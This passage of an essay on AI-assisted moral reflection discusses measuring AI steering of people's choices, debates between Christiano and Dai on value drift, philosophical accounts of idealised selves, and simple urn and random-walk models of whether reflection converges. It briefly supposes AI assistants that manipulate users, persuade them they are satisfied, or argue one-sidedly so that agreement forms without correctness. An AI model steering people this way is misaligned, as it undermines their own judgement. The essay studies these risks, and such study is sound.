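If 65% choose A in the first group and 35% in the second, the AI's instructions changed the result by 30 points. If the conversations helped people find out what they already wanted, they would choose the same job whichever side the AI took, and steering would be close to zero. The comparison between debate and consultancy is a similar test for questions of fact, because it shows how a judge is affected when no one argues for the other side.

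The AI that only splits up the question would have to help people as well as score low on steering, since an AI that nobody listens to would also score low. People who used it should choose the same job more often when they repeat the exercise with a different assistant, and they should be more satisfied a year later than those who thought alone. Wilson's poster experiment also measured later satisfaction. The assistant would have to have no contact with them during that year, because it could otherwise persuade them that they were satisfied.

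## Whether long reflection would end in one place, and a good one

Experiments on deliberation rarely follow anyone for more than a year. The person Christiano imagined in 2012 could think for thousands of years, and the chain of delegates in his 2021 proposal has no fixed end. Nobody can run an experiment that long, so predictions about where such thinking would lead depend on arguments and simple models.

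### What keeps thinking on track

Wei Dai, replying to Issa Rice's 2019 comparison of deliberative procedures, wrote that a person who deliberates alone is highly likely to get stuck or go astray, and that groups often do too. Civilisation as a whole does seem to make progress over very long periods, but Dai considers this at best a fragile process that nobody knows how to preserve reliably or reproduce in an artificial setting. A tree of people who each work for an hour is such a setting, and so is a virtual world with an unlimited computer.

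In another discussion, he gave an example of how good deliberation can depend on people's limitations. Someone wants to alter his own mind so that he is 100% certain that God exists, and only then go on thinking. He can't do it, so he keeps thinking with his doubts intact, and eventually realises that total certainty would have been a bad idea. If he had been able to do it, he would never have found this out. The usual rule for revising a belief *G* after seeing evidence *E* is

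$$P(G \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(E \mid G)\,P(G) + P(E \mid \text{not } G)\,(1 - P(G))}$$

If *P(G)* is exactly 1, the answer is 1 for any possible evidence. If he had been only 99% sure, evidence a thousand times more likely in a world without God than in one with God would have lowered his confidence to about 9%.

The man's wish was a sincere preference about how to deliberate, so an AI that had learned how he wanted to think might have granted it, making his belief perfectly stable. Dai also quoted someone who had resolved to follow a particular theory of rational choice permanently, and was later glad to have been unable to commit to it. Idealised conditions for reflection tend to remove many limits of this kind at once.

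Competition may be another useful limit. In 2021 Dai suggested that people may deliberate as well as they do only because rivals would otherwise overtake them. Today's standards of reasoning come from the European Enlightenment, and he thinks they spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest and catch up in living standards. Without that pressure, he expects these standards to drift much as clothing fashions do, since people choose beliefs partly to show others what sort of person they are. He pointed to recent backsliding on both sides of American politics, but accepted that nobody can have direct evidence of permanent decline.

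### Shielding deliberation from competition

Christiano agrees that drift in people's values is a real problem, but he treats it as separate from alignment, which he defines as building an AI that tries to do what its user wants. An AI could do this while the user's own values got worse. He also doubts that AI is a special danger here. He suggested that changes in work, schooling, family ties and religion over the last few centuries may have caused more change in people's values that they did not endorse than AI will.

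In a 2021 post, Christiano proposed to decouple deliberation from competition. AI systems would make money, fight wars and keep people safe, while people worked out what they wanted at their own pace. The landowner's AI, for example, could manage her marsh, her savings and her lawsuits while she spent ten years thinking about fish. Christiano expected many people to keep living recognisably human lives, gradually changing their norms and raising new generations, because people know and trust that kind of moral change most. He had in mind at least ten years, perhaps a generation, but conceded in the comments that even this might not be realistic.

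He saw several weaknesses in the plan. People have to talk to learn from each other, but every conversation is also a chance to manipulate someone. If the landowner and a fish farmer think separately for fifty years, they can't manipulate or learn from each other, and one may come back hostile. Competition also normally weeds out some bad thinking, because communities that reason badly lose influence to others. Under his plan, such a community's AI systems would protect its share of the world's resources for as long as its errors lasted. He found it "a bit scary" to imagine a world where the only remedy is to wait for its members to recognize their mistakes.

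A commenter objected that an AI may not be able to shield its user from the competition between AI systems. As that competition becomes stranger, the AI may no longer be able to tell what she would want it to do, and if it asks her, she has to think about the competition after all.

Dai and Christiano disagree most about how often people recover from bad ideas. Dai guessed that failures of deliberation could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. He attributed the first 10% mainly to people's ability to make a bad view permanent, so he leaned towards restricting some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible. Such a restriction would protect the man who wants to be certain about God, but it would also overrule him. We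 can't tell from history which guess is closer, because no society has deliberated without the competition that Christiano wants to remove.

Dai also objected to describing the problem as values changing in ways people don't want. Mathematicians care how their beliefs change only because they want the beliefs to be true, and people may likewise care how their values change only because they want the values to be correct. If that isn't the reason, something other than correctness has to distinguish progress in values from drift.

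### The fully informed self

Many philosophers have tried to draw that distinction in terms of information. *Full-information accounts* hold that what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and made no errors of reasoning. In an influential 1986 account, Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, less informed self to want.

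David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody may be able to have all the relevant information at once. A description can't show someone what a very different life is like, so a fully informed person would have to experience each of the lives she might lead. If she lives them one after another, she carries memories from one into the next. Sobel's example was an Amish life, which partly consists in not knowing what many other lives are like. Someone who remembers a dozen other lives can't experience it as an Amish person does. If she instead forgets each life before the next and gets all her memories back at the end, she would remember many conflicting judgements from inside different lives, and she might have no single point of view from which to rank them.

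Connie Rosati added in 1995 that what people can appreciate depends on their character. A person who could appreciate every possible life would need traits that may be incompatible, and she would differ so much from the actual person that it is unclear why her opinion should count. If the doctor became someone who could appreciate the lives of a surgeon, a hermit and a gambler equally, the actual doctor might learn nothing about herself from that person's view of the institute.

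Railton's version contains part of a reply. The informed self acts as an adviser, so she only has to recommend what suits the doctor as she is now, not the life the informed self would enjoy. Defenders can also limit the information to what bears on a particular choice and accept that some lives can't be ranked against each other. These replies work well for short deliberation, since a doctor who spends a month at the institute learns a lot and remains recognisably herself. They are less convincing for centuries of reflection, because the adviser would judge what suits the doctor by values the doctor may not recognise.

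### Choosing among ideal selves

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) extends the difficulty from information to every other part of the procedure. He examines the view that idealised reflection determines what is valuable for a person. People trust a good judge of the time because her answers match the clock, but on this view there is no independent standard against which to check an idealisation.

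Joe Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants a world full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, and he can explain its appeal only by comparing it to happiness and to abstract jazz. The actual Joe is drawn to a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe tells him would be a ridiculous mistake. The actual Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has found something precious or gone mad. A more ordinary case is a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may call it brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will say that it opened her eyes. What is valuable for her then depends on whether her ideal self has read the novel.

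Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing an idealisation and finds a problem with each.

- One could rely on the facts alone. But the facts don't determine whether someone should reflect in a calm mood or a passionate one, or how much weight a simple principle deserves against a strong intuition.
- One could use the method of reflection that the person favours now. But she may be torn between several, and if she learns that her favourite would make her give up something she cherishes, she may reasonably doubt the method.
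- One could use the method she would favour after idealisation. But this is circular, and almost any method can pass the test. A process that brainwashed her into valuing only paperclips could also leave her approving of the process.

Extra checks don't solve the problem. If someone proposes having ten copies of himself think for a thousand years, with ten more reviewing every step, Carlsmith asks why not use a hundred copies or a billion years.

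Carlsmith concludes that a person has to decide how much authority to give each of her hypothetical selves, and that this decision partly creates her values. She can reject an ideal self even if every method of reflection leads to the same one. Choosing a deliberative procedure is therefore a value judgement, and an AI's designers can't avoid making it by calling the procedure "ideal". Carlsmith still thinks the possible selves may agree on a lot. Hardly any of his own would devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can treat those goals as mistakes without knowing which self is the right one.

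Someone might argue that a person can safely bet that all good methods of reflection converge. If they lead to the same result, she gains by deferring to them, and if they don't, every result is equally acceptable. A commenter on the essay objected that this works only for people whose values are still largely undecided. Someone with firm convictions might give up a cause she thinks worth fighting for and get a fairly arbitrary result. She could instead choose a cautious form of reflection that settles what she is unsure about and leaves her convictions unchanged.

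### An urn that always settles

The *Pólya urn*, a standard model in probability theory, shows that a process can be certain to settle down without tending towards any particular place. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this forever. Suppose the red balls are the doctor's reasons for joining the institute and the blue balls are her reasons for staying at the hospital. Each time a reason comes to mind, it leads her to think of another on the same side.

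If there are $R_n$ red balls after *n* draws, their share is $S_n = R_n/(n+2)$. The expected share after the next draw is

$$\mathbb{E}[S_{n+1} \mid S_n] = S_n\,\frac{R_n + 1}{n+3} + (1 - S_n)\,\frac{R_n}{n+3} = S_n$$

so the urn has no tendency to move towards red or blue. Each new ball also matters less than the one before. After 1,000 draws, another ball changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With probability 1, the share settles at some final value. But after any number of draws, every possible number of red balls from 1 to *n* + 1 is equally likely, so the final share can be anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability.

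Now suppose two copies of the doctor start with the same two reasons and think separately. Both will reach a settled view, but half the time they will favour different jobs. The chance that their final shares are within ten percentage points of each other is only

$$1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$$

The earliest reasons matter most. If the first reason that comes to mind favours the institute, she has a 75% chance of ending up mostly in favour of it, and if the first three all do, the chance is about 94%. In this model, her settled view depends only on which reasons happened to come up first, but she might take it as a sign that she has found out what she wants.

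The model leaves out evidence and argument. Nothing about the two jobs affects which ball she draws, and no ball ever leaves the urn. A real argument can discredit a hundred earlier reasons at once, as when someone explains the card puzzle to a group that has it wrong. One can add evidence to the model in a simple way. Suppose that in a fraction ε of the rounds, the new ball comes from outside the urn and is red with probability *p*. Then

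$$P(\text{next ball is red}) = \varepsilon p + (1 - \varepsilon)\,S_n$$

and the share of red always settles at *p*, whatever happened early on. If the institute really is the better job and all the outside balls are red, every copy of the doctor eventually reaches the right answer. If the outside balls come from an adviser who always argues for the hospital, every copy ends up agreeing on the hospital instead. The adviser produces stability and agreement without correctness.

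Even good evidence can take effect slowly. If one new ball in ten comes from outside and all of those are red, the number of balls must grow about a thousandfold to halve the expected share of blue. Reflection could therefore look as inconclusive after a century as after a week, even if there is a right answer and the doctor is moving towards it.

### Whether different people would agree

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote two essays for Forethought in 2025 that bear on whether anything would lead people who reflect on their values to the same conclusions. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. *Convergence and Compromise* gives several reasons to doubt that most people with power would come to aim for that range.

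People widely agree that health, wealth and freedom matter, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter both want people to be healthy. With much greater technological power, the first might want to create undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires in it, which the second would consider a waste.

People have also done very little reflecting so far. Two people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse picture reflection as an at least partly random walk. If two people each take *n* steps of length 1 in random directions, the typical distance between them is

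$$d = \sqrt{2n}$$

which is about 14 after a hundred steps and about 1,400 after a million. Unlike the urn, the walk never settles, so on this picture long reflection would not even be stable. Like the urn, however, a purely random walk leaves out any pull from evidence or argument.

MacAskill and Moorhouse question whether the decline of slavery and the spread of democracy show such a pull, because people who grew up with modern values will naturally approve of the direction in which values have moved. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, and that advantage could disappear when human labour no longer has economic value. Past reforms often happened because the people who suffered protested and organised. Chickens can't protest or organise, and people could design digital minds never to complain.

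Their main argument covers both the case where moral truths exist and the case where they don't. If they exist, reflection might lead people to the same beliefs, but the truth might seem so alien that people would not act on it. If moral beliefs do motivate people, they might prefer not to learn the truth, much as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity.

If there are no moral truths, MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason for people's values to converge exactly. Two people who became classical utilitarians, and so cared only about the balance of happiness over suffering, would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently for their values to match. They call such open choices "free parameters". If there were only ten, each with two equally attractive answers, two people who settled them independently would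 have about a one in a thousand chance of agreeing on all ten.

This argument depends heavily on *No Easy Eutopia*. If getting most of the ten right were almost as good as getting them all right, people would not have to agree so exactly. The argument is also about the best futures, and Carlsmith's point about the bricks and the cats suggests that people who never agree on the best future could still agree on many futures to avoid.

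### Trading instead of agreeing

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a very good future is more likely to come through partial agreement and trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant world of a familiar kind, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Only a fraction of people, weighted by power, would have to find the right view and act on it, and in principle that fraction could be as small as one in a million. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Partly because of such arguments, he now puts it at 5 to 10%.

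Trade makes disagreement less harmful, but somebody still has to reflect well. Trade can also fail if one group makes threats, or if early decisions rule out the best futures before the reflection is finished.

Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, invited EA Forum readers to discuss the essays with Moorhouse. The *Better Futures Discussion Thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes two groups that might find it difficult to reach a bargain. One thinks a great future must stay recognisably human, and would find a world run by AI successors empty even if nothing in it were morally offensive. The other thinks a great future must be radically different from humanity today. Both want to prevent obvious catastrophes but may disagree profoundly about what should come next. Dividing up the galaxies would satisfy both groups only if neither cared much about what the other did far away.

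Dai is more pessimistic about the reflection itself. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill explored the idea that society should cultivate people's ability to reflect on their values and organise collective deliberation so that better arguments win. Dai replied that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that most lack both the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well. He added that people hold moral views partly to gain status, and that few will discuss this because doing so lowers their status. He thinks a solution would require at least a breakthrough in meta-philosophy, one of the routes on Rice's list, and that it would have to convince everyone.

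AI systems could explore far more arguments than people can, but Dai points out that the number of arguments and counter-arguments grows exponentially. If each argument has three serious replies, the twentieth round of replies contains

$$3^{20} \approx 3.5 \text{ billion}$$

arguments. A person who read one a minute without sleeping would need more than 6,600 years. Someone therefore has to choose which lines of argument to follow, and philosophers who have read the same literature already reach different conclusions.

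Dai fears that AI systems will get better at producing persuasive arguments than at judging them, because training works best where feedback is quick and easy to get, and philosophy offers very little such feedback. He also grants that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, since philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. That would help only if the systems could tell good arguments from bad ones. In the urn example, drawing faster would settle the doctor's view sooner without making it more likely to be right.
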